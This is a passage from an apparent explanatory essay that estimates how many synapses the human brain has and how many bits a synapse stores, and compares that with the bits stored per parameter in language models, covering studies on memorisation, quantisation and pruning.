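The higher densities could still be right for much of the cortex. *Of mice and men* (2025) gives about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre in human temporal cortex. At densities of 0.41 to 0.49 synapses per cubic micrometre, this implies 16,000 to 19,000 synapses per neuron, or 255 to 305 trillion for 16 billion neurons. The calculation combines data from different regions and laboratories, so it is weaker evidence than a direct count, but it is the main reason to allow for a total well above 200 trillion.

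Mouse data can't settle how many synapses a human neuron has. *Primate neuronal connections are sparse in cortex as compared to mouse* (Wildenberg et al., 2021) reconstructed 15,748 synapses in the primary visual cortex of adult macaques and mice. The macaque neurons received one-half to one-fifth as many synapses as similar mouse neurons. The sample had 107 macaque neurons and 81 mouse neurons, according to the University of Chicago's announcement, *UChicago, Argonne study finds mouse neurons have two to five times more synapses* (2021).

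Wildenberg and colleagues suggest that the reason is the upkeep synapses require. They trained artificial networks on cognitive tasks and penalised them for creating and maintaining connections. Larger networks then had fewer connections per unit, but this did not happen when the networks were penalised for activity instead. The result makes the explanation plausible, although a trained network can't show what happened in evolution.

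The finding doesn't extend to the whole cortex. The review *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque* reports that mouse neurons have more spines than neurons in the macaque's visual cortex but fewer than those in its prefrontal cortex, the area at the front of the brain. *Pyramidal cells in V1 of African rodents are bigger, more branched* reports that prefrontal neurons have more spines in primate species with a larger prefrontal cortex, while the number of spines per neuron in primary visual cortex is about the same across those species.

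In temporal cortex, by contrast, human neurons seem to have more synapses than mouse neurons. *Structural characteristics of local cortical networks wired by distance dependent connectivity rules* (2026) uses 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre for mouse cortex. Dividing that by the 137,600 neurons per cubic millimetre that *Of mice and men* gives for mouse temporal cortex yields about 5,100 synapses per neuron, roughly half the figure from the epilepsy patient's sample. An estimate for the human brain therefore has to include which cortical areas its figure per neuron came from.

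### Choices that change the count

Even a perfect map of every synapse would leave open which ones to count.

| Choice | Effect on the count |
| --- | --- |
| Whole brain instead of neocortex | Multiply by 1.1 to 2.3 |
| Childhood peak instead of adult | Multiply by 2 to 10, on weak evidence |
| Connected pairs of neurons instead of synapses | Divide by about 1.04 to 1.6 in human samples |
| Only synapses that currently transmit | Multiply by about 0.75, if humans resemble mice |

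Children have more synapses than adults because the developing brain makes more than it keeps and removes the excess, a process called pruning. AI Impacts quotes Wikipedia's figures of 10¹⁵ synapses at age three and 1 to 5 × 10¹⁴ in adulthood, a decrease by a factor of 2 to 10. If adults have 200 trillion, the brain would have to lose four in five of its synapses. The childhood figure comes from the same passage that misapplied Drachman's figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron, so it is best treated as an upper limit. Forecasts that aim to match adult performance should use the adult count anyway.

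An ordinary artificial layer has one weight between any two connected units, but one neuron can make several synapses on another. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex, 96.5% of connections consisted of a single synapse and 3% of two, an average of about 1.04 synapses per connection. This average is too low because the software often broke an axon into pieces and treated them as separate cells.

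Shapson-Coe and colleagues therefore corrected one axon by hand. Of its 397 partners, 72% received one synapse, 16% two, 7% three and 2% four. One partner received 53. The average is at least 1.6 synapses per partner, though the team chose this axon because it had an unusually strong connection. *Digital Reconstruction of the Neuro-Glia-Vascular Architecture* describes a computer model of rat cortex with about 37 million synapses in 8 million connections, a much higher average of 4.6. The model placed those synapses according to rules, so the human sample is better evidence for humans.

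Some synapses are called silent because they have no effect on a resting neuron. Excitatory synapses normally have two kinds of receptor for the transmitter glutamate. AMPA receptors pass current as soon as glutamate binds, but magnesium ions block NMDA receptors until the cell's voltage rises. A synapse with only NMDA receptors is therefore silent at rest.

*Filopodia are a structural substrate for silent synapses in adult neocortex* (Vardalaki, Chung and Harnett, 2022) examined 2,234 protrusions on neurons in the visual cortex of four adult mice. About a quarter of the synapses lacked AMPA receptors, and these were on filopodia, thin protrusions without the rounded head of an ordinary spine. When the team released glutamate at single protrusions in brain slices, all 21 spines responded but none of the 22 filopodia did. With AMPA receptors blocked, filopodia responded only after the team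 removed magnesium, which normally blocks NMDA receptors, so they had working NMDA receptors.

Silent synapses can become active. When Vardalaki and colleagues repeatedly paired glutamate with a spike in the receiving neuron 10 milliseconds later, AMPA responses appeared at filopodia within minutes, but ordinary spines did not change. A count that compares synapses with parameters should therefore include silent synapses, just as it includes zero weights that training can change, although an estimate of the brain's current activity could leave them out.

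## How many bits can one synapse store?

The size of a synapse can probably hold about 3 to 5 bits. This is its raw capacity, the number of bits needed to specify its state. Its retrievable capacity counts only what a network can store with a learning rule and read back through its neurons' activity. In most models of memory, this is less than one bit per synapse, and often less than a tenth of one. If we compare synapses and parameters by how much information they store, the choice between these measures can change the number of parameters per synapse more than fiftyfold. Which two neurons a synapse connects can also carry information.

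### Pairs of synapses as a test of precision

The number of distinguishable strengths depends on how widely strengths range and how precisely the brain sets each one. Precision is harder to measure because it requires comparing two synapses with the same history. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) compared pairs of synapses that a single axon had made on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair receive the same spikes and are exposed to the same activity in the receiving cell, so learning should give them the same strength. Any difference between them therefore measures imprecision.

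The team reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories, from electron microscope images. The block measured 6 × 6 × 5 micrometres and contained 449 synapses, 287 of them on spines wholly inside it. It yielded ten usable pairs, and tissue from two other rats added seven. The team estimated each synapse's strength from the volume of its spine's head, since larger heads go with larger synapses, more receptors and a higher chance of releasing transmitter.

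The paired spines were nearly the same size. Their median coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.083, and small spines matched as closely as large ones. For 127 pairs that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites, the median was 0.39, and these spines were no more alike in size than random pairs. Spines on the same dendrite with different axons didn't match either. This supports the idea that paired spines match because they share a history on both sides of the synapse.

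The largest spine head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues divided this range into levels, spaced so that 69% of the spines set to a given level would fall within its limits:

N = log 60 ÷ log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

In a normal distribution, 69% of values fall within 1.015 standard deviations of the mean. Each level is about 17% larger than the one below, and 26 such steps cover a 60-fold range. Specifying one of 26 levels takes about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26).

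Bartol and colleagues call 26 a minimum, because measurement errors make pairs look less alike than they are. But the median error was only about 1%, and two features of the calculation make the estimate too high. First, 31% of the spines set to a given level will have volumes that belong to a neighbouring one. If all levels are equally common, this ambiguity removes about 1.2 bits, leaving 3.5. Second, a standard deviation calculated from only two values is more often too low than too high, so the median over many pairs understates the true variation. If sizes vary normally around each level, the coefficient of variation should be at least 0.12, which gives at most 18 levels. With both corrections, about 3 bits remain.

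All of these figures describe the size of synapses. Bartol and colleagues didn't measure the synapses' strength or test whether a neuron responds differently to neighbouring sizes. An observer with an electron microscope could tell the sizes apart, but the brain has to rely on the signals that the synapses transmit. The sample is also small, with 17 pairs from one part of the hippocampus in three young male rats.

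### Estimates from the spread of sizes

Samavat and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured with Information Theory*, also analyzed spine volumes from the same part of the rat hippocampus. They sorted the spines into non-overlapping size bins, set the bin width using the precision of matched pairs, and calculated the information from the number of spines in each bin. They found 24 sizes and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits per synapse. The method no longer assumes that all sizes are equally common, but it still relies on the matched pairs to estimate precision.

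Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, arrived at 1.9 to 3.4 bits without using pairs at all. They collected published spine measurements from several mammals, including mice, rats, macaques and humans, and fitted smooth curves to the distributions. The information in such a distribution is

H = −∫ ρ(x) log₂[ρ(x) Δx] dx

Here ρ(x) is the probability density of size x, and Δx is the smallest difference in size that counts. A broader distribution or a smaller Δx gives more bits.

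Karbowski and Urban derived the resolution from theory. A spine's shape depends on filaments of the protein actin, and they assumed that the number of actin molecules across a spine fluctuates like a random count. For spine volume in the rat hippocampus they get 2.7 to 2.8 bits, close to the 3 bits that remain of Bartol and colleagues' estimate after the two corrections. Raising or lowering the resolution by half changes their estimates by up to 40%.

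However, a wide spread of sizes doesn't show that the sizes store information. Karbowski and Urban find more information in spine length, 4 to 5 bits, than in volume. But the length of the neck, which joins the spine's head to the dendrite, did not match in Bartol and colleagues' pairs, so a shared history doesn't seem to control it. Much of the variation in length may have nothing to do with memory. The matching volumes in those pairs are better evidence of storage, because they show that a reproducible process sets volume.

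### How a network reads its synapses

A memory has to be recalled as activity in neurons. The simplest model of this is a network that Willshaw and two colleagues described in 1969, in which each synapse is either on or off. A memory is a pattern, meaning a small set of neurons that are active together. All synapses start off, and storing a pattern switches on every synapse between two of its members. To recall the pattern, the network activates some or all of its members, and a neuron fires if enough of these active neurons connect to it through synapses that are on.

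Suppose a network stores the pattern ABC, then ADE, BDF and CDG. Storing the last three switches on the synapses between D and each of A, B and C. If A, B and C now become active, D receives input from all three and fires too, although it wasn't part of the first pattern.

Errors like this limit the capacity. Suppose a network has N neurons, each pattern has M members, and half of the synapses are on. A neuron outside the pattern fires by mistake if all M of its synapses from the members happen to be on, which has a probability of (½)^M. Nearly N neurons are outside the pattern, so to keep the expected number of mistakes to about one, M has to be about log₂ N, or 20 neurons in a network of a million.

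Each pattern switches on about M² of the N² synapses, but later patterns partly overlap with earlier ones. It therefore takes about 0.69 × N² ÷ M² patterns to switch on half of them, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Naming the members of one pattern takes about M × log₂ N bits, which equals M² because M is log₂ N. Multiplying the two gives the total:

(0.69 × N² ÷ M²) × M² = 0.69 × N² bits

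The network can store at most 0.69 bits per synapse, which is 69% of the 1-bit raw capacity of an on-off synapse. The network's capacity is lower if more or fewer than half of the synapses are on.

Even this limit depends on how reliably the network must recall patterns. *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses* (Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel, 2014) gives a limit of 0.69 bits per synapse if a randomly chosen pattern must almost certainly be recalled without errors, and 0.23 bits if every stored pattern must be.

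### The cost of overwriting

A Willshaw network can't keep learning forever. It only switches synapses on, so after enough patterns they are all on and any cue activates every neuron. To keep learning, a network also has to weaken synapses, which erases old memories.

In a rule that Amit and Fusi proposed in 1994, a synapse has a set probability of switching on when both of its neurons are active, and a set probability of switching off when only one is. Each new pattern therefore damages the earlier ones a little, and eventually the oldest can no longer be recalled. With this rule and one presentation of each pattern, Dubreuil and colleagues find a limit of 0.083 bits per synapse, about an eighth of the Willshaw figure.

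Capacity falls because the network stores its memories unevenly. Each pattern has to start out stronger than recall requires so that it can survive later ones, which means the newest memories take up more capacity than they need. Networks with continuous strengths have the same problem. Dubreuil and colleagues cite a drop from 0.14 to 0.05 bits in the Hopfield model, another standard model of memory. *Forgetting leads to chaos in attractor networks* (2021) reports that a network that gradually forgets has about a fifth of the capacity of a comparable network that doesn't.

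Repetition recovers some of the loss. The table shows results from Dubreuil and colleagues for on-off synapses. Every row except the last gives a limit for infinitely large networks.

| How the network learns | Condition | Bits per synapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Willshaw rule | A given pattern comes back perfectly | 0.69 |
| Willshaw rule | All patterns come back perfectly | 0.23 |
| Many presentations | Synapses weaken as often as they strengthen | 0.35 |
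| Many presentations | Each presentation shares only 80% of the pattern's active neurons | 0.12 |
| One presentation | Old patterns fade | 0.083 |
| One presentation | Old patterns fade, 10,000 neurons | about 0.013 |

The last row follows from their result that a network of 10,000 neurons can store 7,800 patterns with about 15 active neurons each. Each pattern takes about 160 bits to specify, so the network's 100 million synapses store 1.3 million bits in total. They count a pattern as stored if it has at least a 50% chance of being recalled perfectly. Accepting patterns with some errors raises the number of patterns to about 10,400, and adding inhibition that offsets differences in pattern size raises it to 12,000.

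Small networks do worse because the number of active inputs varies by chance, and this variation averages out very slowly as networks grow. Dubreuil and colleagues find that networks of 10,000 to a million neurons reach only 20 to 40% of the limit for one presentation, even when every pattern has the same number of active neurons. Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex and found about 16,000 neurons, so the results for small networks may be closer to what a local circuit can store.

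In *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, Barrett and van Rossum (2008) studied a simpler task, in which a single neuron has to tell learned patterns from new ones. The answer is only yes or no, so each pattern can contribute at most 1 bit. This means their figures are not directly comparable with Willshaw's 0.69, which counts all the bits in a recalled pattern. With few synapses and the best learning rule, an on-off synapse stored about 0.11 bits. Synapses with continuous, unbounded strengths also reached 0.11.

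Barrett and van Rossum found that above a certain number of synapses per neuron, the capacity per synapse falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of synapses. Quadrupling the number of synapses then only doubles what the neuron can store. The threshold depends on how many inputs are active at once. When only 0.5% are active, it is about 10,000 synapses, which is similar to the number on a hippocampal neuron. Adding more strength levels makes almost no difference below the threshold, but above it the capacity at first rises in proportion to the number of levels and then plateaus.

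For this reason, the 26 sizes, or 4.7 bits of raw capacity, don't provide 4.7 times the memory of an on-off synapse. Finer levels could still help a neuron with many synapses and densely active inputs.

### The limit for a single unit

A better learning rule might outperform all of these models. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner avoided the question of learning rules by asking whether any weights exist that give the right answers. She considered a unit like the artificial one described earlier, with n inputs and an output of either 0 or 1. If n is large and the patterns are random, suitable weights almost certainly exist for up to 2n patterns, and almost certainly don't for more. A unit with 10,000 inputs could therefore memorise the answers to 20,000 patterns. Each answer is 1 bit, so the n weights store 2n bits, or 2 bits each.

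Gardner's result assumes that weights have unlimited precision and can be positive or negative. It also assumes that patterns are random and unrelated, and that 0 and 1 are equally common answers. The unit needs no safety margin, so a slight disturbance can flip an answer. Real synapses violate most of these conditions because they are noisy, have limited precision and can't freely change sign.

Unlimited precision adds little usable storage. A weight that can take any value has infinite raw capacity, but only 2 bits of it are retrievable here. The limit for on-off weights is about 0.83 bits, a result by Krauth and Mézard cited in *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (2021). A weight with 26 levels should fall between the two. The 2021 paper also finds that networks with on-off synapses can store about as much as networks with continuous ones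 when both use a simple rule that strengthens connections between neurons that are active together.

For on-off synapses and patterns with very few active neurons, Dubreuil and colleagues cite an upper bound of 0.29 or 0.45 bits per synapse, depending on whether the number of active neurons varies between patterns. These bounds require every pattern to be stored perfectly, and under that requirement the Willshaw rule stores 0.23 bits. That is about half the higher bound, so better learning rules have limited room for improvement in this setting.

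*The storage capacity of Potts models for semantic memory retrieval* reports that networks that recall whole patterns are widely believed to store at most a fraction of a bit per synapse, but nobody has proved a general limit. Nearly all of these calculations use random patterns, whereas real experiences have regularities. A brain that exploits those regularities could remember more experiences with the same number of bits.

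### Unreliable release

Many spikes release no transmitter, but the models above assume that a synapse transmits every spike with the same effect. Bartol and colleagues consider release probabilities of 0.1 to 0.5, so between half and nine-tenths of spikes would have no effect on the receiving cell.

A single spike therefore says very little about a synapse's strength. Suppose a synapse is equally likely to have a release probability of 0.2 or 0.5, and somebody observes whether one spike releases transmitter. The information gained is

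H(0.35) − ½[H(0.2) + H(0.5)] ≈ 0.07 bits

Here H(p) is the information in a yes-or-no event with probability p, and 0.35 is the average of the two release probabilities. The synapse stores 1 bit, but one spike reveals only about 7% of it. (The size of the response when transmitter is released could add to this.)

Repeated spikes reveal more. To estimate a release probability p with a coefficient of variation CV takes

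n = (1 − p) ÷ (p × CV²)

spikes. For a CV of 0.083, the variation within pairs, this comes to about 1,300 spikes at a release probability of 0.1 and about 145 at 0.5. At one spike per second, collecting them takes 22 minutes and 2.4 minutes, respectively.

Bartol and colleagues used this formula to explain how such noisy synapses can be so closely matched. They suggest that the chemistry controlling spine size averages activity over minutes or longer, and point to an enzyme, CaMKII, that adds up calcium signals over such periods. But a person recognises a face in well under a second, which leaves time for only a few spikes at each synapse, so the full precision of a synapse's size can't influence recognition through that synapse alone.

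A neuron can still get a fairly reliable total by adding many inputs, even though each synapse on its own is close to random. If 200 spikes arrive at different synapses with a release probability of 0.2, the expected number of releases is 40, with a standard deviation of about 6, or 14% of the total. This is accurate enough for a memory that depends on the sum of many inputs, as in a Willshaw network, but it doesn't let the neuron recover the strength of each synapse.

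Bartol and colleagues suggest that this kind of noise could save energy, or that it might work like dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of an artificial network to stop it from memorising its examples too closely. These benefits would not make the strengths easier to read. Spines also change size spontaneously, so some of the stored precision may not last.

### Information in the wiring

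A synapse can also carry information through its location. The adult brain keeps forming new synapses and removing old ones, so learning can change which neurons are connected. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* (Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues, 2014) divides a synapse's capacity into the information in its weight and in its location. The raw limit is the logarithm of the number of possible strength levels for weight, and of the number of possible targets for location.

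For a synapse that could contact any of 20 billion cortical neurons, the limit is

log₂(2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 34 bits

This is about seven times the 4.7 bits for synapse size. If the brain could use all of these bits, a synapse would store far more information in its address than in its strength.

Part of the 34 bits encodes the order in which a neuron's targets are listed, which doesn't affect the wiring. For a neuron with 10,000 outgoing synapses, leaving out the order saves about 12 bits per synapse, so specifying the wiring takes about 22 bits per synapse.

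Geometry removes most of the rest. A new synapse can form only where an axon already passes close to a dendrite, and neuroscientists call such places potential synapses. Stepanyants, Hof and Chklovskii (2002), in *Geometry and Structural Plasticity of Synaptic Connectivity*, estimated that real synapses occupy about a quarter of these places in the mouse neocortex and the rat hippocampus. Whether a given place is occupied is then worth H(0.25), or 0.81 bits. With four places for every synapse, this comes to

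0.81 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 3.2 bits per synapse

Axons and dendrites can also grow into new areas, which would add options, but adult neurons mostly keep the same large branches. So 3.2 bits is a more realistic raw figure than 34, although it comes from rodents.

Some of this wiring may be random and hold no memories, even though random connections take as many bits to describe as learned ones. The genome holds 750 million bytes, or about one bit for every 33,000 synapses, so genes can specify very little of the wiring directly. They can set general rules, such as which types of cell connect, but chance or experience has to determine the details.

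The wiring must also affect recall to be useful. Knoblauch and colleagues show how this could work in a Willshaw network. Synapses that are still off after learning contribute nothing, so the brain could remove them without changing what the network recalls. In their small example, this leaves 28 of 49 synapses, which together hold the same information as the original 49.

The gain is larger when fewer synapses are on. According to Dubreuil and colleagues, a Willshaw network with a fraction g of its possible synapses on stores ln(g) × ln(1 − g) ÷ ln 2 bits per possible synapse. Dividing by g gives the capacity per synapse left after pruning. For g = 0.25, that is 0.58 ÷ 0.25, or about 2.3 bits. Most of the 3.2 raw bits would then be retrievable, at least in a very large network with suitable patterns and no overwriting.

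Knoblauch and colleagues simulated a network that removes unused synapses and grows new ones at random places while keeping the total constant, since adults can't start with a fully connected brain and prune it. Synapses that support a memory survive, so over time more of them end up where they are useful. This takes many repetitions of the same memories, which they suggest the hippocampus could provide by replaying them. They conclude that wiring may store much more information than synaptic strength does.

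That conclusion is plausible for the model but unproven for the brain. It depends on the brain replaying memories often enough and keeping the right synapses. No experiment has measured how many bits a real circuit stores in its wiring, and the simulated networks have a simpler layout than cortex.

*Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* combines the two kinds of information. It cites Stepanyants, Chklovskii and their co-authors for a raw total of 5 to 10 bits per synapse, then divides by ten to allow for redundancy, which leaves about 1 bit. The paper calls the factor of ten plausible but doesn't derive it. It assumes the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, for a total of 10¹⁵ bits. With 200 trillion synapses, the same method gives 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 25 terabytes.

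Wiring also complicates the comparison with artificial networks. A fully connected layer has a weight for every possible connection, and a weight of zero means no connection, so the weights specify the wiring. If a group of neurons can move its synapses among four times as many places as it has synapses, a matching layer would need about four weights per synapse, three of them zero at any given time.

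## How many bits does one artificial parameter store?

Each parameter of a well-trained language model stores about 2 to 4 bits of what the model has learned, although computers usually use 16 or 32 bits to represent it. In most models of memory, a synapse stores less than one retrievable bit. A synapse would then store somewhere between a thirtieth and a third as much information as a parameter. Using the synapse's raw capacity instead brings the ratio close to one, but that compares the most a synapse could hold with what a parameter has been found to store.

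### Occupied and stored bits

A weight's number format determines how many bits it occupies. A 32-bit weight can take about four billion values, an 8-bit weight 256, and a 4-bit weight 16. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the rough size of the number, as a power of two), and seven for the finer digits.

*70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) examined recent language models and found that they use only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents. The exponent carries about 2.6 bits of information in its 8 bits of storage, while the sign and the finer digits use nearly all of theirs, so each weight carries roughly 11 bits. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) gives a similar estimate of 10 to 12 bits. Even 4-bit weights carry less than 4 bits of information, according to *Approaching Shannon Bound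 with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026), because a few of the sixteen possible values are far more common than the rest.

Such a weight has a raw capacity of eleven bits, the counterpart of the 4.7 bits for the size of a synapse. Raw capacity doesn't measure how much a network has learned, because the random starting values of an untrained network also take up a lot of space. To measure what a network has stored, researchers have to test what it can reproduce.

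### Memorising random strings

Ordinary text is a poor test of memorization because a model may predict a sentence well just from knowing English. In *How much can language models memorize?* (2025, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on random strings. Knowing one random string doesn't help predict another, so a model that predicts its training strings better than chance must have stored something about them.

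The measure comes from data compression. If a model gives a string the probability p, a standard method can use the model to encode the string in −log₂ p bits. The number of memorised bits, m, is the saving:

m = T × log₂ V − (−log₂ p)

T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words that a model handles as single units) in the string, and V is the number of possible tokens. A negative result counts as zero. Tan, Du and Feng repeated the experiment in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) with strings of 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so each string contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model can encode one of these strings in 100 bits, it has memorised 604 bits.

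A model trained on only a few strings memorises nearly all of them, so the amount it memorises grows as data are added. Once the data exceed what the model can hold, that amount levels off. Dividing this maximum by the number of parameters gives the capacity per parameter. Across their study, Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, and they estimated the capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision doubled the space for each parameter but raised its capacity only from about 3.5 to 3.83 bits.

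The replication got a similar result. Tan and colleagues retrained all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters and measured 3.95 bits per parameter after 256,000 training steps, which amounts to about 12,000 strings across the whole model. Strings the model had never seen scored less than a quarter of a bit each. The figure was 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, and by the end it was still rising by 2 to 4% each time the number of steps doubled, so the true limit may be a little higher.

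But the 3.6-bit figure does not hold for all networks or tasks. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach on another family of transformers (the network design behind current language models) and found only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter when the models had to learn random labels for their inputs. Capacity also depends on where in a network the parameters sit, so the 3.6-bit figure is an average over weights that do different jobs. Tan and colleagues froze their model and trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter. About 37,000 such weights stored 3.06 bits each when attached to the model's fully connected layers, and 2.03 when attached to its attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text.

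### Storing facts

In *Physics of Language Models*, a Meta paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured something closer to knowledge. They invented people with random names and six attributes (birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender) and wrote short biographies from sentence templates. A birth date had 12 × 28 × 200 possible values, or about 16 bits, and the six attributes together came to 47.6 bits per person. Models got credit only for the facts, not for predicting the wording around them.

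Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 10 million people, showing each fact 1,000 times in varied wording. The best models stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter, and depth and width made little difference. The models could also use the facts. After training on questions about half of the people, they answered questions about the other half nearly as well as they completed the original biographies. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits left the capacity at 2 bits per parameter.

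Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits comes from what each experiment counts. A model trained on biographies uses some parameters to learn grammar and to recognise the same fact in different sentences, and the measured capacity excludes this learning. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person a single fixed biography, the capacity fell slightly, which they attributed to the model memorising sentence structures. Random strings have no wording to learn, so every stored bit counts. Differences in training and in the estimation method probably matter too, but nobody seems to have worked out how much each contributes.

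Less training lowers both figures. With 100 showings of each fact instead of 1,000, Allen-Zhu and Li found about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was irrelevant, describing other people who each rarely reappeared, capacity for the useful facts fell by up to a factor of 20 at 100 showings. Showing the useful facts 1,000 times brought capacity back to within a factor of 1.3 of the level for 100 showings without the irrelevant text. Real training text contains many rare facts and a lot of irrelevant material, so 2 bits is better treated as the amount a parameter can store than the amount it typically stores. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the sizes of closed models from the facts they know, uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

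### Weights with few levels

Quantisation means rounding weights to fewer possible values. Developers do it to save memory, but it also shows how precise a weight must be to keep the information it stores. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, rounding a trained model's weights to 4 bits cut its capacity from 2 to 0.7 bits per parameter. They suspected that a model trained at low precision from the start would have a higher capacity than this.

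Paudel and Sheshappanavar tested this with similar biographies in *Linger and Lose* (2026). They trained models on the same data at five precisions, the lowest of which allowed each weight only the values −1, 0 and 1. Such a weight can hold at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. The table gives their results for models of about 25 million parameters. The last column assumes that capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights.

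| Weight format | Bits occupied | Bits of fact stored | Bits of fact per 16 bits of space |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 16 | 1.64 | 1.6 |
| 8-bit | 8 | 1.68 | 3.4 |
| 4-bit | 4 | 1.23 | 4.9 |
| 3-bit | 3 | 0.90 | 4.8 |
| Three-valued | 1.58 | 0.41 | 4.2 |

(The input and output layers had 4-bit weights in every row but the first, so the last column is approximate.)

An 8-bit weight thus stores as much as a 16-bit one. A 4-bit weight stores about three-quarters as much, but only if the network is trained with weights limited to 16 levels. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar rounded their finished 16-bit models to 4 bits, at most 0.17 bits per parameter survived, and with fewer than 4 bits nothing measurable did. Training at 16 bits evidently spreads the stored information over more digits than it needs.

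The three-valued result is the least certain. Under the usual training schedule, which gradually shrinks the updates, these models reached a higher capacity and then lost most of it, ending at 0.16 bits per parameter. The whole drop came from birth months. The models never learned to predict them but became extremely confident in wrong guesses, and the penalty for those guesses cancelled out the credit for facts they still knew. The table uses a schedule that shrinks the updates quickly at the end, which avoids the collapse. Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge the collapsed models had actually lost. Their largest models had about 50 million parameters, so the figures may also differ for models of commercial scale.

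Results on general performance seem more favourable to low precision. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *The case for 4-bit precision*, ran more than 35,000 tests on models of up to 176 billion parameters and found that, for a given total number of bits, 4 bits per weight was almost always best. *QuEST* (2025) also favours about 4 bits for models trained at low precision, although training was stable even with 1-bit weights. In *ParetoQ* (2025), three-valued, 2-bit and 3-bit weights performed about equally well and often beat 4-bit ones, while two-valued weights were clearly worse.

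The tie in *ParetoQ* seems to conflict with the table, where a three-valued weight stores less than half as much as a 3-bit one, but the two studies measure different things, and rounding harms rote memory more than general ability. *Bits and Memories* (2026) rounded a model of 410 million parameters to 4 bits. By the paper's measures, the model lost nearly three-quarters of the passages it could recite word for word, but slightly under half of its ability to predict text. At 8 bits it lost almost none of either. Low-precision models may also need more training to catch up. Earlier studies, recounted in *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026), found that models with 2 bits or fewer per weight need more text before they stop improving.

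Researchers have tried to put the cost of low precision into a formula. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), by Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, models it as a smaller effective number of parameters, an approach that *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) also takes:

loss = A ÷ (N × f)^a + B ÷ D^b + E

The loss is the model's prediction error, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, E, a and b are fitted constants. The factor f approaches 1 as precision rises. Paudel and Sheshappanavar measured a quarter of full capacity for three-valued weights, and they calculate that the fit by Kumar and colleagues gives a close value for f, about 0.25. This agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because Kumar and colleagues had trained models only at 3 to 16 bits and the prediction depends on an extra term from their appendix.

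The amount of information a parameter stores varies even among artificial networks. Four three-valued weights store about as much as one 16-bit weight, so whether a synapse is equivalent to one parameter depends partly on which network the parameter comes from.

### Removing weights

Pruning means deleting weights or fixing them at zero. How much a network loses when pruned depends on how close it is to its storage capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model learns a set of facts almost perfectly if they total no more than about 1.8 bits per parameter. Storing 90 million bits of facts therefore takes about 50 million parameters. If a model with 500 million parameters learned the same facts and nothing else, it would store only 0.18 bits per parameter, and nine-tenths of its parameters would not be needed to store them.

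That doesn't mean anyone could delete nine-tenths of the trained model. In models close to full capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li found that removing the last layer could destroy much more than that layer's share of the knowledge. They mention this result only in passing and don't include the experiment in the paper, but it suggests that the stored facts are spread across layers. By contrast, models trained from the start without any of the fully connected layers between their attention layers still stored about 2 bits per remaining parameter after 1,000 showings of each fact.

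Weights can also store facts without being in constant use. Allen-Zhu and Li tested mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights. With 32 experts per layer, each token used 8.8% of the parameters, yet capacity per parameter fell by only a factor of 1.3. Likewise, a synapse that is rarely active could still count fully as storage.

Some networks produce many zeros by themselves. *TernaryLM* (2026) trained a model with 132 million three-valued weights and ended up with 60 to 62% zeros in the middle layers and 45 to 55% in others. Deleting these connections changes nothing in the output. At 60% zeros, and with −1 and 1 equally common, specifying a weight takes 1.37 bits. Dividing this among the 40% of connections that remain gives

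1.37 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 3.4 bits per connection

Most of this information lies in which connections exist, much as a synapse's location can hold more than its strength.

### From bits to parameters per synapse

By information, the number of parameters per synapse, k, depends on which two capacities go into the division.

| Bits per synapse | Bits per parameter | k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.7, raw (size) | 3.6, retrievable | 1.3 |
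| 4.7, raw (size) | 11, raw | 0.4 |
| 0.1 to 0.7, retrievable | 2 to 3.6, retrievable | 0.03 to 0.35 |
| 2.3, retrievable if wiring counts | 2 to 3.6, retrievable | 0.6 to 1.2 |

The figure of 1.3 divides a raw capacity by a retrievable one, so it only seems to confirm the simple assumption. Using raw capacity for both is consistent but not very informative, because the developer chooses the raw capacity of a weight. Storing the same model at 8 bits per weight instead of 16 would raise k without changing what either system has learned.

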